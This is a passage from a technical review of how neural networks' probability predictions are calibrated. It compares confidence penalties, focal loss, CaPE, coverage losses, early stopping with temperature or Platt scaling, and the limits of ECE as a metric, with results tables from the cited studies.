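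| River Raid | 45% / 62% / 83% | 1.07 / 1.21 / 1.87 | 0.568 / 0.558 / 0.567 |
| Bank Heist | 71% / 81% / 92% | 1.83 / 1.91 / 2.81 | 0.581 / 0.546 / 0.599 |
| H.E.R.O. | 23% / 58% / 69% | 0.37 / 0.72 / 0.90 | 0.285 / 0.334 / 0.332 |
| Road Runner | 26% / 50% / 75% | 1.24 / 1.63 / 2.93 | 0.608 / 0.565 / 0.642 |
| FaceMed | 28% / 59% / 72% | 0.13 / 0.76 / 1.04 | 0.159 / 0.475 / 0.231 |

The time-dependent penalty raised coverage on all six datasets, by 22 to 49 percentage points, but coverage reached 90% only on Bank Heist. On the other five, the intervals missed between 17% and 31% of the true times instead of 10%, so the predictions were much less overconfident than before but still not calibrated.

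The predicted times became less accurate on every dataset except River Raid. The increase in error ranged from 3% in Bank Heist to 45% in FaceMed, where the average error grew from about 7 years to more than 10.

FaceMed's intervals also grew from 6 years to 47. A correct interval for someone of known age spans about 19 years, as calculated earlier, and not knowing the exact age widens it somewhat. Even at 47 years, the intervals contained only 72% of the true times. Many must therefore have been in the wrong place, which a penalty on confidence can't fix.

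In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the constant penalty both improved coverage and reduced the error on four of the five games. In Road Runner, for example, coverage rose from 26% to 50% while the error fell from 0.608 to 0.565. On FaceMed, however, the constant penalty tripled the error, to about 22 years. These results are more mixed than the trade-off the paper describes, in which models with no penalty or a constant one have consistently lower errors but coverage of at most 70%. Coverage with the constant penalty reached 81% in Bank Heist. Someone who needs accurate times would have to check them separately, because a search based only on the ECE of marginal probabilities would not detect such errors.

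### Losses that discourage certainty

Researchers have tried several other ways to prevent extreme probabilities, mostly in image classification. Label smoothing, which Huang and colleagues used in instruction tuning, replaces targets of 1 and 0 with values such as 0.95 and 0.05.

An entropy penalty, also called a confidence penalty, leaves the targets unchanged and lowers the loss when the model spreads its probability more evenly. The loss is $-\ln p_y-\beta H(p)$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the actual outcome, $H(p)$ is the entropy of the prediction, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty.

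Focal loss reduces the weight of cases that the model already predicts well. The loss for each case is

$$-(1-p_y)^{\gamma}\,\ln p_y,$$

which is ordinary cross-entropy when $\gamma=0$. With $\gamma=2$, a case whose outcome had a predicted probability of 0.9 counts only 1% as much as it would under cross-entropy.

A weakness of all these methods is that their modified losses, unlike cross-entropy, generally aren't lowest at the true probability. The table shows the prediction with the lowest expected loss for each true probability. The last column is for an outcome that looks certain during training because the network has memorised it.

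| Loss | True probability 5% | True probability 75% | True probability 95% | Memorised outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 5% | 75% | 95% | 100% |
| Label smoothing, targets 0.95 and 0.05 | 9.5% | 72.5% | 90.5% | 95% |
| Logit penalty, $\lambda=0.05$ | 8.5% | 71.5% | 91.5% | 96.5% |
| Entropy penalty, $\beta=0.5$ | 16% | 67% | 84% | 90% |
| Focal loss, $\gamma=2$ | 25% | 60% | 75% | 100% |

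These methods improve calibration when the underconfidence they introduce roughly cancels the overconfidence from memorisation. If there is little memorisation, they make well-calibrated probabilities worse. The distortion matters most for rare events and near-certain ones. For example, focal loss with $\gamma=2$ would turn a patient's 5% risk into 25%, which could lead doctors to treat many patients unnecessarily.

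Focal loss slows memorisation because it leaves little to gain once a prediction is fairly confident. At a predicted probability of 90%, the push towards 100% is about 3% as strong as under cross-entropy. But focal loss doesn't limit the probability of a memorised outcome, so with enough training the network could still approach 100%.

Liu and colleagues tested focal loss and an entropy penalty on real and simulated data, tuning the strength of each on validation data. One task was to predict from 0.3 seconds of dashcam video whether a car would crash within the next two seconds. Most of the true probabilities are probably low, because only about 16% of the test clips ended in a collision. The entropy penalty raised ECE from 0.044 to 0.145, and focal loss raised it to 0.091. AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.832 and 0.822.

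They found the same problem in their face-photograph simulation when they set the risk of disease to the person's age divided by 250, which keeps nearly everyone's risk below 40%. ECE rose from 0.031 to 0.077 with the entropy penalty and to 0.083 with focal loss. When they divided age by 100 instead, which spread the risk over the whole range, both methods cut ECE by more than half. Whether such a loss helps therefore depends on where the true probabilities lie, which is usually unknown before training.

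### Training towards observed frequencies

Instead of discouraging all confident predictions, we can discourage only those that don't match the observed frequencies. Liu and colleagues developed a method for this called Calibrated Probability Estimation (CaPE). It works as follows:

1. Train the network with cross-entropy and keep the version with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data, before it has memorised many outcomes.
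2. Continue training with ordinary cross-entropy, which improves discrimination.
3. At regular intervals, calculate the network's current predictions for all training inputs and group inputs with similar predictions. Then train for one epoch towards the frequency of the event in each input's group.
4. Alternate between steps 2 and 3 until training ends.

Suppose 200 training inputs have predictions of about 0.95, but the event happened for only 150 of them. Step 3 gives all 200 a target of 0.75, whatever their own outcomes. The two patients with nearly identical scans would therefore get the same target, as long as their predictions are still similar.

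The simpler version of the grouping sorts the predictions into bins of equal size. The smoothed version calculates the target for input $i$ from the inputs with the nearest predictions, weighting each input $j$ by $\exp(-(\hat p_i-\hat p_j)^2/\sigma^2)$ so that closer predictions count more. This avoids sudden jumps at the edges of bins.

CaPE's results depend heavily on when the calibration step begins. If it begins too early, the predictions are still close to random, so the groups formed from them have little to do with risk. In a simulation with five levels of risk, starting the step in the first epoch raised the average KL divergence between predicted and true probabilities from 0.043 to 0.064 with bins, and from 0.044 to 0.056 with smoothing.

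CaPE would also fail if it began too late. Once a network has memorised its training outcomes, nearly all inputs with predictions close to 1 did have the event, so the calibration step changes nothing. Carrell and colleagues found that ECE on training data stays near zero, which shows that this problem is real. CaPE has to prevent memorisation because it can't detect it afterwards.

### CaPE and its rivals on weather forecasts

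Liu and colleagues compared CaPE with other methods on radar maps from the German weather service. Given three maps from the past half hour, the network predicted whether average rainfall over a 300 by 300 kilometre square would be higher an hour later. They used 20,000 examples for training and 3,000 for testing.

An alternative, MMCE (maximum mean calibration error), adds a direct measure of miscalibration to the loss. For every pair of training cases in a batch, it multiplies the gap between outcome and confidence in one case by the gap in the other, and gives the product more weight if the two confidences are similar. If a model is overconfident in predictions of around 90%, many of their gaps have the same sign, so the products add up to a large penalty. The penalty is small when positive and negative gaps cancel out. MMCE therefore does not inherently push predictions towards 50%, but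 like CaPE's calibration step, it relies on training outcomes that the network might memorise.

Another competing method was a deep ensemble, which here averaged the probabilities from five networks with different random starting weights. Averaging reduces the influence of chance patterns that only one network has learned.

| Method | AUC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, stopped early | 0.776 | 0.109 | 0.206 |
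| Focal loss | 0.762 | 0.083 | 0.203 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.790 | 0.105 | 0.198 |
| MMCE | 0.767 | 0.085 | 0.201 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.799 | 0.074 | 0.188 |
| CaPE with bins | 0.790 | 0.052 | 0.184 |
| CaPE with smoothing | 0.790 | 0.051 | 0.184 |

CaPE halved ECE and also improved AUC. Improving both is more useful than improving calibration alone, because it suggests that the network can keep learning real patterns after ordinary training would have to stop. Focal loss and MMCE improved ECE but lowered AUC somewhat. The ensemble had the best AUC, but it took five times as much training, and every forecast requires running five networks. CaPE needs only one network, plus regular passes over the training data to update the targets. Liu and colleagues left combining CaPE with an ensemble for later work.

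CaPE also had the lowest Brier score in the other two real tasks, though by small margins. In predicting five-year survival from images of lung tumours, its Brier score was 0.232, compared with 0.240 for early stopping. CaPE's binned version had slightly worse ECE than early stopping (0.1231 compared with 0.1225), while its smoothed version had 0.095. With only 158 test images, differences this small could easily be due to chance. In predicting collisions, MMCE had the lowest ECE, 0.029 compared with 0.032 for CaPE.

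These tasks all have one yes-or-no outcome per input, and Liu and colleagues didn't apply CaPE to sequences. With sequences, step 3 could calibrate each next-entry prediction, but the resulting marginal probabilities can still be miscalibrated, as in the example of patients who switch states.

### Penalties can make later recalibration harder

A confidence penalty can improve calibration straight after training but be a poor choice if we plan to recalibrate the model anyway. Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, found that networks trained with confidence-reducing methods had better-calibrated predictions at first, but that these predictions were harder to improve further with temperature scaling or similar methods. Networks trained without such a penalty could end up better calibrated after recalibration, because their overconfidence was easier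 to correct.

The label-smoothing row in the table above shows one way this can happen. We have to enlarge the logits by 13% to turn 72.5% back into 75%, but by 31% to turn 90.5% back into 95%, so a single temperature can't do both. A more flexible correction could, but it would need more held-out data. A penalty can also squeeze many different cases into a narrow range of probabilities, where small errors easily hide the differences between them.

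Wang, Feng and Zhang proposed an "inverse focal loss", which reverses focal loss by giving more weight to the cases the model already predicts well. This makes the model more confident, and the recalibration step then corrects its confidence.

Yang and colleagues compared their penalty with no penalty and with a constant one, but not with an unpenalised model recalibrated on the same validation data. Their experiment shows that the penalty improves on plain cross-entropy, but not that the improvement required changing the training.

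### Extra losses help only if they target the problem

Ray and Srivastava (2026), in *VOLTA*, cast doubt on whether additional losses help calibration at all. Their image classifier takes features from a network pretrained on a large image collection, passes them through a small second network, and compares the result with one learned prototype per class. They started with four additional losses and removed them one at a time. The losses were meant to separate the two closest prototypes, reconstruct the prototypes, keep the prototypes distinct, and bring images of the same class together.

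Removing any one of the four made no measurable difference on CIFAR-10. ECE was 0.024 with all four and between 0.022 and 0.024 with one removed. Reducing the depth of the second network raised ECE to 0.032.

This is weak evidence against losses designed for calibration, because none of the four losses measures calibration or limits confidence; they all shape the network's internal features. Each result is also an average over only three training runs, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. In the paper's main comparison, the simplified model without these losses has an ECE of 0.010. This is hard to reconcile with the ablation, where removing any one of them left ECE above 0.02.

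A more relevant method, which Ray and Srivastava used for comparison, adds 0.1 times the variance of the logits to the loss, much like a logit penalty. It had an ECE of 0.089, while the same kind of network without the penalty had an ECE of roughly 0.03 to 0.05. With ten classes, a penalty this strong means that predicting about 92% minimizes the loss even when the label is certain. CIFAR-10 labels are nearly always certain, so the penalty probably raised the ECE by making the model underconfident. The model's accuracy, 88.6%, was the highest in the comparison.

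### A loss based on coverage

Yang and colleagues used coverage only to test their finished models, but Remy, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) turned it into a training loss in *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss*. Their models reconstruct an image from incomplete measurements, such as the raw data from an MRI scanner. Many images fit the same measurements, so the model samples a range of possible ones.

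Images have no natural order from low to high, so we can't cut off the lowest and highest 5% of the samples. Their method picks a reference image and calculates the share of samples that are closer to it than the true image is. If the model is right, this share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the samples are too similar to each other, the true image is often either closer to the reference than nearly all of them or farther from it than nearly all of them, so the shares cluster near 0 and 1.

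Let $F_\psi(\alpha)$ be the fraction of training cases in which the share is at most $\alpha$, when the rule $\psi$ chooses the reference images. The loss is

$$\mathbb E_{\psi}\int_0^1\big(F_\psi(\alpha)-\alpha\big)^2\,d\alpha,$$

averaged over many rules. Training adds a multiple of this to the model's ordinary loss.

Using many rules prevents errors from cancelling. Suppose two measurements are equally common, and the fraction of shares below one half is 0.7 for one and 0.3 for the other. The average is the correct 0.5, although the model is wrong in both cases. A second rule might give 0.6 and 0.4, which also average to 0.5. But applying the first rule to the first measurement and the second rule to the second gives an average of 0.55, which reveals the error. Remy and colleagues therefore include rules that switch between reference images in this way. They prove that, under mild conditions,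 the loss is zero only if the model's distribution is exactly right for almost every measurement, so unlike ECE, it can't be zero for a model that ignores its input.

Remy and colleagues tested the coverage loss on three imaging problems: MRI, reconstructing an object from the way it scatters waves, and recovering the state of a fluid. All the models were overconfident at first, and more training with the ordinary loss didn't help. They compared the coverage loss with two losses based on strictly proper scoring rules, using a separate calibration test that none of the models had trained on. A calibrated model scores about 0.67 on this test, and an overconfident one scores lower. On the scattering problem, the coverage loss reached 0.68, while the other two reached 0.53 and 0.57. It was the only loss that passed the test on all three problems. On MRI, however, one of the proper scores had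 a smaller coverage error, so the two measures of calibration gave conflicting results there.

The proper scores may have fallen short because training uses limited batches of data and can stop before it reaches the right distribution. In a simple example that Remy and colleagues worked out, the energy score, one of the two scores, barely changed with the spread of the samples when their average was off. It therefore provided little signal for correcting the spread.

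Better calibration again had drawbacks. The samples were 15% to 58% more spread out than those of a model trained for equally long without the coverage loss. The average of the samples was as accurate as before on two problems, but on MRI its quality fell by 0.8 decibels, or about 20% more squared error. Individual samples were less accurate on all three problems, as we would expect when a model stops understating its uncertainty.

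The improvement on MRI also depended on the number of sampling steps. These models turn random noise into an image in a series of steps, and training used 20. With 100 or 500 steps, which should give more accurate samples, the MRI model became overconfident again and did worse than the model without the coverage loss. It had apparently learned, in part, to compensate for errors caused by taking only 20 steps. On the other two problems, calibration held at every number of steps.

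On four simpler problems, where ordinary training already gave nearly calibrated results, the coverage loss made little difference. It was significantly better than both alternatives in only one of 48 comparisons.

Remy and colleagues didn't test their training method on sequences of words, actions or health states, and applying it there would require some changes. The method calculates how a small change in the network's parameters would alter each sample. The brightness of a pixel can change gradually, but a sampled health state either stays the same or jumps from healthy to ill.

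## Should training stop early, or continue and be recalibrated?

Early stopping is a common safeguard against overfitting. We measure cross-entropy on validation data after every epoch and keep the model from the epoch where it was lowest. But cross-entropy is the sum of calibration error and refinement error, so it can be lowest at an epoch where calibration error is already rising and refinement error is still falling.

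In the worked example, early stopping would keep the early checkpoint, which has a cross-entropy of 0.647, and discard the late one, which has 0.787. Recalibration can't improve the early checkpoint, which is already calibrated, but it lowers the late checkpoint's cross-entropy to 0.562. The late checkpoint is therefore the better choice if we are going to recalibrate.

### Temperature, Platt and isotonic recalibration

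Temperature scaling, which corrected the late checkpoint by dividing its logits by 2.68, uses the temperature $T$ that minimises cross-entropy on held-out data.

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the cross-entropy is a convex function of $1/T$, which makes $T$ easy to find. At the best temperature, the average entropy of the predictions equals their cross-entropy on the held-out data. For the late checkpoint, both are 0.56 after scaling. This equality is the entropy calibration condition from earlier, applied to single predictions.

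The method fails when the model gets every held-out case right, which can easily happen with a small held-out set. The loss then keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and the recalibrated probabilities go to 0 and 1. Berta and colleagues guard against this by mixing a uniform prediction into the result with weight $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the number of held-out cases.

With two outcomes, temperature scaling can't move a probability across 50%, so the rain forecaster who says 60% before every dry day would still say more than 50% at any temperature. Platt scaling can move it across because it adds an intercept, changing the logit from $z$ to $az+b$. With $a=4$ and $b=-5$, her 90% becomes 98% and her 60% becomes 3%. The ranking and the AUC stay the same as long as $a$ is positive.

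Platt scaling can be extended to several classes by multiplying the logits by a matrix and adding an intercept for each class. This adds many more parameters, which makes overfitting more likely, and it can change which class has the highest probability. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes the most probable class.

Isotonic regression doesn't assume a particular formula. It fits the non-decreasing curve with the lowest loss by merging neighbouring groups of predictions, as in the reliability diagrams of Dimitriadis and colleagues. It can correct almost any miscalibration that preserves the order of the risks. However, it needs more data, it can produce probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, and merging predictions creates ties, which can change the AUC. When Berta and colleagues applied it to models built from decision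 trees, it did considerably worse than temperature scaling.

### Choosing the epoch by its loss after recalibration

Berta and colleagues propose to stop on refinement error alone and leave calibration for later. Their procedure is:

1. After each epoch, compute the model's logits on the validation data.
2. Find the temperature that minimises the validation cross-entropy, and record the cross-entropy at that temperature.
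3. When training ends, keep the model from the epoch with the lowest recorded value.
4. Divide that model's logits by its temperature.

The recorded value is the estimate of refinement error. Using the same validation data to choose the temperature and measure the loss makes the estimate slightly too optimistic. In the reported experiments, this did no worse than cross-validation, perhaps because the method fits only one number. The temperature search takes 30 steps on logits that are already available, so it adds little computation to training.

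They plotted both errors for a ResNet-18, the image network that Yang and colleagues used, as it trained on CIFAR-10. Neither error was at its minimum at the epoch with the lowest validation cross-entropy. The procedure selected a later epoch, where the cross-entropy was higher before scaling but lower after it. They had switched off weight decay to make the effect larger in this plot, so its usual size has to be estimated from their benchmarks.

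The table shows test cross-entropy for two networks on three image collections, averaged over ten runs of 300 epochs, this time with weight decay. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. All the final models were temperature-scaled, so the differences come only from the choice of epoch.

| Network | Images | Epoch chosen by cross-entropy | Epoch chosen by cross-entropy after scaling | Reduction |
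|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 4% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 0.983 | 3% |
| ResNet-18 | SVHN | 0.120 | 0.119 | 1% |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.120 | 2% |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.771 | 3% |
| WideResNet | SVHN | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0% |

These gains are modest, and only those on CIFAR-100 clearly exceed the variation between runs. Accuracy also rose by about half a percentage point on CIFAR-10 for both networks, but it hardly changed on CIFAR-100.

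Stopping on the Brier score is simpler and did about as well on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but on CIFAR-100 it was no better than stopping on cross-entropy. The Brier score penalizes confident mistakes less, so it takes longer to rise as the logits grow. On a benchmark of tabular data, Berta and colleagues found that the epoch with the lowest cross-entropy came earliest on average. The epoch with the lowest Brier score came later, and both came later still when the scores were measured after temperature scaling.

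That benchmark covered 196 datasets and three kinds of model. On the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 cases, the procedure usually lowered test cross-entropy and often improved accuracy and AUC. On smaller datasets the results were too noisy to show an advantage. A dataset of 10,000 cases left 1,600 for validation, which gives a rough idea of how much held-out data the method needs.

The procedure also helps little on easy tasks such as SVHN, or when the two errors reach their minima at about the same epoch. Berta and colleagues found that the learning-rate schedule and the strength of regularisation affect how calibration error changes during training, so the procedure has less to correct when the set-up keeps that error steady. Penalties that reduce confidence can also make later recalibration harder, as described earlier.

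### Why the two errors have different minima

Berta and colleagues also worked out a case in which both errors have exact formulas. Two equally common classes have normally distributed features with opposite means and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The model computes a logit $w\cdot x$, and $w^*$ are the weights that give the true probabilities. Two quantities then determine everything:

$$\text{confidence}=\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w},\qquad \text{expertise}=\frac{w^\top\Sigma w^*}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}.$$

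Confidence is the standard deviation of the model's logit within a class, and it doubles when the weights double. Expertise depends only on the direction of the weights. Refinement error depends only on expertise and falls as expertise rises. Calibration error is zero exactly when confidence equals expertise.

For example, a model with an expertise of 2 has an error rate of 16%. If its confidence is 5, its logits are 2.5 times too large, and dividing them by a temperature of 2.5 removes all of its calibration error without affecting refinement. If one class were more common than the other, we would also need an intercept.

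Training does not guarantee that a model's confidence matches how well it separates the classes. Berta and colleagues showed this by analysing logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, as the numbers of features and training cases grow in a fixed ratio. Calibration error and refinement error reached their minima at different penalty strengths. In one example, with half as many features as cases, the best possible model had an error rate of 10%. Choosing the penalty that minimised refinement error and then recalibrating gave a cross-entropy 2% lower than choosing the penalty that minimised cross-entropy directly. In other settings the reduction reached 25%.

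Whether calibration error or refinement error reaches its minimum first depends on the data. When most features are about equally informative, calibration error reaches its minimum under the stronger penalty, which corresponds to an earlier epoch, as happens with images. When a few good features are hidden among many poor ones, refinement error reaches its minimum first. The model that discriminates best is then still underconfident, and recalibration has to enlarge its logits. Training longer therefore may not improve discrimination, and the procedure chooses an early epoch if refinement error was lowest there.

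The theory varies the penalty and not the number of epochs, and Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the two are only roughly interchangeable.

### Recalibrating a predictor of success

A recent example shows how much recalibration can do without changing the ranking. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that fill in the masked positions of a text over many steps instead of writing it from left to right. The paper describes a predictor trained to look at a partly written solution after each block of 32 tokens and estimate the probability that the final answer will be correct.

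They tested it on 20,744 partial and finished solutions to school-level maths problems, after fitting Platt scaling on separate data. Scaling left AUC at 0.913 but reduced ECE from 0.095 to 0.021, the Brier score from 0.130 to 0.111, and cross-entropy from 0.464 to 0.359. If we take the last two drops as estimates of the calibration error, miscalibration made up about 15% of the original Brier score and 23% of the original cross-entropy.

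Part of the miscalibration probably came from the training loss, which gave correct and incorrect solutions equal total weight even though most solutions were correct. This weighting shifts the logits down by a roughly constant amount. Platt scaling can undo such a shift with its intercept, but temperature scaling can't.

Recalibration did not change the order of the candidates, so the same continuation scored highest. Oh and colleagues used the original scores in their main experiments and did not attribute any gain in accuracy to recalibration.

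They also warn that one correction fitted on all the data doesn't guarantee calibration at every stage of a solution. Their own predictor did fairly well at each stage, with an ECE of 0.031 after the first block and 0.019 for finished solutions. Two simpler signals were poorly calibrated on late, unfinished solutions. The language model's confidence in the tokens it had written had an ECE of 0.033 overall after recalibration, but 0.226 on the late solutions. The model's answer when asked whether the solution so far was correct had an ECE of 0.079 overall and 0.265 on the late ones. A single correction for a health history could fail in the same way, with a good ECE over 100 years but poor probabilities in the first ten.

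### Rescaling the logits before sampling

When we sample sequences, we can either recalibrate the next-entry probabilities and sample again, or keep the samples and recalibrate the proportions we calculate from them.

If we rescale the next-entry logits, all the samples still come from one model, so the probabilities we count from them are consistent with each other. But the ranking of later entries can change, as it did for patients A and B. The marginals also may not become calibrated, because we normally fit the temperature on predictions made from the true past.

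Rescaling each step can also give different probabilities to sequences that were equally likely. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2023) describes a model that chooses between "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door", each with a probability of 30%. The first word is "tap" 60% of the time and "close" 30%. At a temperature of 2, these probabilities become proportional to $\sqrt{0.6}$ and $\sqrt{0.3}$, which makes "close door" 41% more likely than each of the others. Rescaling the probabilities of whole sequences would keep all three equal, but we can't compute it exactly. Shih and colleagues approximate it by fine-tuning the model on reweighted training sequences.

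A higher temperature can make sequences less varied. In an example from Mattei and Loureiro, the first of two tokens is a 1 with probability 51%. After a 1, the second token is nearly a coin toss, and after a 0 it is almost certain. Lowering the temperature makes the first token more predictable, but it also makes a 1 more likely, and so makes the second token less predictable on average. As the temperature falls from 1/3 to 1/10, the second effect is stronger, and total entropy rises from 1.06 to 1.08 nats. The change is tiny, and it is an open question whether anything similar matters in real language models.

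Padding is a bigger practical problem for data like Yang and colleagues' games. Suppose that after a game has ended, the model gives "end" a probability of 99.9% at the next entry and divides the rest equally among the other 18 actions. A temperature of 2.68 would lower the probability of "end" to 68%, and sampled games would keep restarting after they had ended. A single temperature for the whole sequence would therefore have to stay close to 1, just as the constant logit penalty had to be weak. Separate temperatures for early and late entries would avoid this and, unlike the search for penalty coefficients, would require no retraining. Yang and colleagues didn't try them.

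The best evidence on rescaling before sampling comes from question answering. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) fitted one temperature to the next-token logits of three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It took ten samples per question and, as in Nakkiran and colleagues' study, defined the model's confidence as the share of samples that gave its most common answer.

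On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, ECE was between 0.09 and 0.49 at fixed temperatures of 0.5 and 1, and between 0.06 and 0.16 with fitted temperatures. The tables show more miscalibration at 1 than at 0.5, but a lower temperature should make overconfident models worse, so the two labels may be swapped. On SQuAD, where the model reads a passage containing the answer, ECE was already about 0.05 and fitting the temperature didn't improve it. But the AUC of Qwen2.5-7B rose to 0.73, from 0.53 and 0.62 at the two fixed temperatures.

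So rescaling did change the ranking here, and usually improved it. Some of the change may instead have occurred because a new temperature can change which answer is most common, and the AUC then describes confidence in different answers.

Lamb and colleagues also tried a more flexible correction, a small network that chooses a temperature for every token, but it did worse than a single temperature. For Llama 3.1 on Natural Questions, its ECE was 0.149, compared with 0.057 for the single temperature. They argue that the network overfits to filler words, which are common but carry little information about whether the answer is right. This is a reason for caution about using separate temperatures in other sequences, although two or three temperatures for different periods would have far fewer parameters to overfit.

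### Recalibrating each probability after sampling

The alternative is to treat each estimated marginal as an ordinary prediction. For the probability of being ill in year 10, we would compare the share of sampled sequences in which each held-out patient is ill that year with whether the patient was actually ill, then fit a Platt or isotonic correction. This directly corrects the probability we want to use, and a strictly increasing correction leaves its AUC unchanged.

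But the corrected probabilities can contradict each other. Suppose a model gives a patient a 95% chance of being ill in year 1, and a 95% chance of being ill in year 2 if she was ill in year 1, or 5% if she was healthy. Her marginal probability of being ill in year 2 is then 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%. Applying the same temperature of 2.68 to each of these four probabilities separately changes the first three to 75%, 75% and 25%, which imply a marginal of 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%. But it changes the original marginal from 90.5% to 70%, so no single distribution has all four corrected probabilities.

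Separate corrections for different years can produce more obvious contradictions, such as a higher chance of having died by year 5 than by year 10. They also cover only the questions we fitted them for. For example, the chance of falling ill at some point can't be calculated from the yearly marginal probabilities, so it would need its own correction.

Recalibration is also harder with few samples. If an event occurs in none of 100 sampled futures, its estimated probability is zero, and temperature scaling can't change that because the logit is infinite. Isotonic regression can replace the zero with the event's frequency among held-out patients who also got zero, but it gives all of them the same risk. Rescaling before sampling can help distinguish between these patients because it makes rare events appear in more of the samples.

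One way to keep the probabilities consistent would be to weight the sampled histories so that each event's weighted share matches its corrected marginal. Any set of weights on whole histories defines a single distribution, so the probabilities computed from it can't contradict each other. This works only if the samples include the necessary histories, because an event that never occurs in them has zero probability under any weighting.

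If a clinic uses the model for only one fixed question, such as five-year survival, the contradictions don't matter and a direct correction is simpler. It is unclear whether a direct correction would also be more accurate, because Lamb and colleagues adjusted only token probabilities, not the sampled shares.

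## What can the metrics not reveal?

Recalibration can correct only errors that we can measure. Test data contain outcomes, not true probabilities, so a metric can improve a lot while the predicted probabilities get barely any closer to the true ones. Simulations with known probabilities show how closely each metric follows the real error in the predictions.

### When the true probabilities are known

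The table shows seven of the methods that Liu and colleagues compared on face photographs. In this version of the comparison, a person's risk of disease is their age divided by 100. The typical error is the root mean squared difference between estimated and true probabilities, in percentage points.

| Method | Typical error | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 20.5 | 0.218 | 0.123 |
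| Focal loss | 20.3 | 0.220 | 0.053 |
| Early stopping, temperature scaling | 16.5 | 0.205 | 0.057 |
| Early stopping, Platt scaling | 15.7 | 0.202 | 0.043 |
| Deep ensemble | 13.8 | 0.199 | 0.043 |
| CaPE with smoothing | 13.2 | 0.197 | 0.046 |
| Fresh outcomes at each epoch | 10.7 | 0.190 | 0.041 |

Focal loss had less than half the ECE of early stopping, but its probabilities were just as wrong. Platt scaling and fresh outcomes had nearly the same ECE, although their typical errors were 16 and 11 points. The Brier score ranked the methods correctly except for the first two, which were almost tied. Temperature scaling lowered the mean squared error by 35% but did not change AUC.

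The Brier score is less useful for comparing methods that differ little. In the version where most risks are low, the typical error was 4.7 points with fresh outcomes and 7.4 with a deep ensemble, but the Brier scores were 0.110 and 0.113. With 2,329 test photographs, each score had a standard error of about 0.005, larger than the difference between them. Comparing the two models case by case reduces the standard error of the difference to about 0.001, by my estimate, because most of the randomness comes from outcomes they share.

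In FaceMed, the time-dependent penalty halved ECE and cut cross-entropy by 46%, but Yang and colleagues report that the typical error against the true marginal probabilities fell only from 18.5 to 17.2 points.

The Brier score fell by 4%, from 0.3464 to 0.3328, and this small drop was the accurate one. The mean squared error fell by 0.0045 per state, or 0.0136 over the three states, the same amount as the Brier score. This match supports the earlier guess that the published Brier scores are sums over the states.

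ECE can halve with little benefit because it doesn't measure grouping loss, the error from giving the same probability to people with different risks. A network that misjudges people's ages from their faces makes this error, and penalizing its confidence doesn't help it judge age.

### A calibrated model rarely has an ECE of zero

Even with perfect calibration, the observed frequency in a bin differs from the average prediction by chance. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so chance gaps add up instead of cancelling. For a bin with $n_b$ cases and a true frequency of $p$, the expected gap is about

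$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_b}}.$$

In a bin of 100 cases with a true frequency of 50%, chance alone produces an average gap of 4 percentage points between the observed and true frequencies. If Liu and colleagues used 15 bins for their 2,329 photographs, a perfectly calibrated model would have had an ECE of about 0.03. Much of the 0.041 to 0.046 for the best methods in the table could therefore be noise, which helps explain why ECE couldn't rank them.

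Binning can also hide errors. If a model predicts 60% for half the cases in a bin and 50% of them occur, but predicts 70% for the other half and 80% of them occur, the gaps cancel when the bin is averaged. Using more bins reduces this problem but leaves fewer cases in each bin, which makes the estimates noisier.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the combined effect by simulation. They fitted smooth curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers, generated artificial test sets from the curves, and compared the estimated calibration error with the known value. They used the root mean squared gap instead of the mean gap. The best number of bins grew with the size of the test set, and bins with equal numbers of cases consistently gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width. Image classifiers make most predictions with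 high confidence, so equal-width bins put nearly all cases in the top bin. Yang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both used bins with equal numbers of cases.

Two corrections reduced the bias further. The debiased estimator subtracts the part of each squared gap that chance would produce, which is about $\bar y_b(1-\bar y_b)/(n_b-1)$ for a bin with observed frequency $\bar y_b$. The sweep estimator starts with a few bins and adds more as long as the observed frequency rises from each bin to the next. The sweep estimator's average bias was about 30% smaller on the realistic simulations, but the debiased estimator did better when the model was perfectly calibrated. The simulated curves always rose with confidence, as the sweep estimator assumes, so the comparison may favour it somewhat.

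The choice of estimator can change which recalibration method is selected. Roelofs and colleagues used each estimator to choose among three methods for the ten classifiers. Selecting by ordinary ECE gave the best method for three classifiers, while selecting by the sweep estimator gave it for seven.

No estimator makes up for a small test set. In another of their simulations, detecting a miscalibration of 2% took more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500, neither ordinary ECE nor the sweep estimator reliably detected a miscalibration of 10% or less.

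To find out how much of an ECE is noise, we can keep the model's predictions, draw artificial outcomes from them so that the predictions are correct by construction, and calculate the ECE. Repeating this many times gives the range of ECEs we would expect from a perfectly calibrated model with the same predictions and number of cases.

### Calibration without bins

A model's ECE can depend heavily on the number of bins. Suppose an event occurs in half of all cases, and a model assigns those cases a probability of 0.501 and the others 0.499. With one bin, its ECE is almost zero. With two equal bins, the observed frequencies are 0% and 100%, and the ECE is about 0.5. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) notes that binned estimates are not consistent, meaning they need not approach the true value however much data there is.

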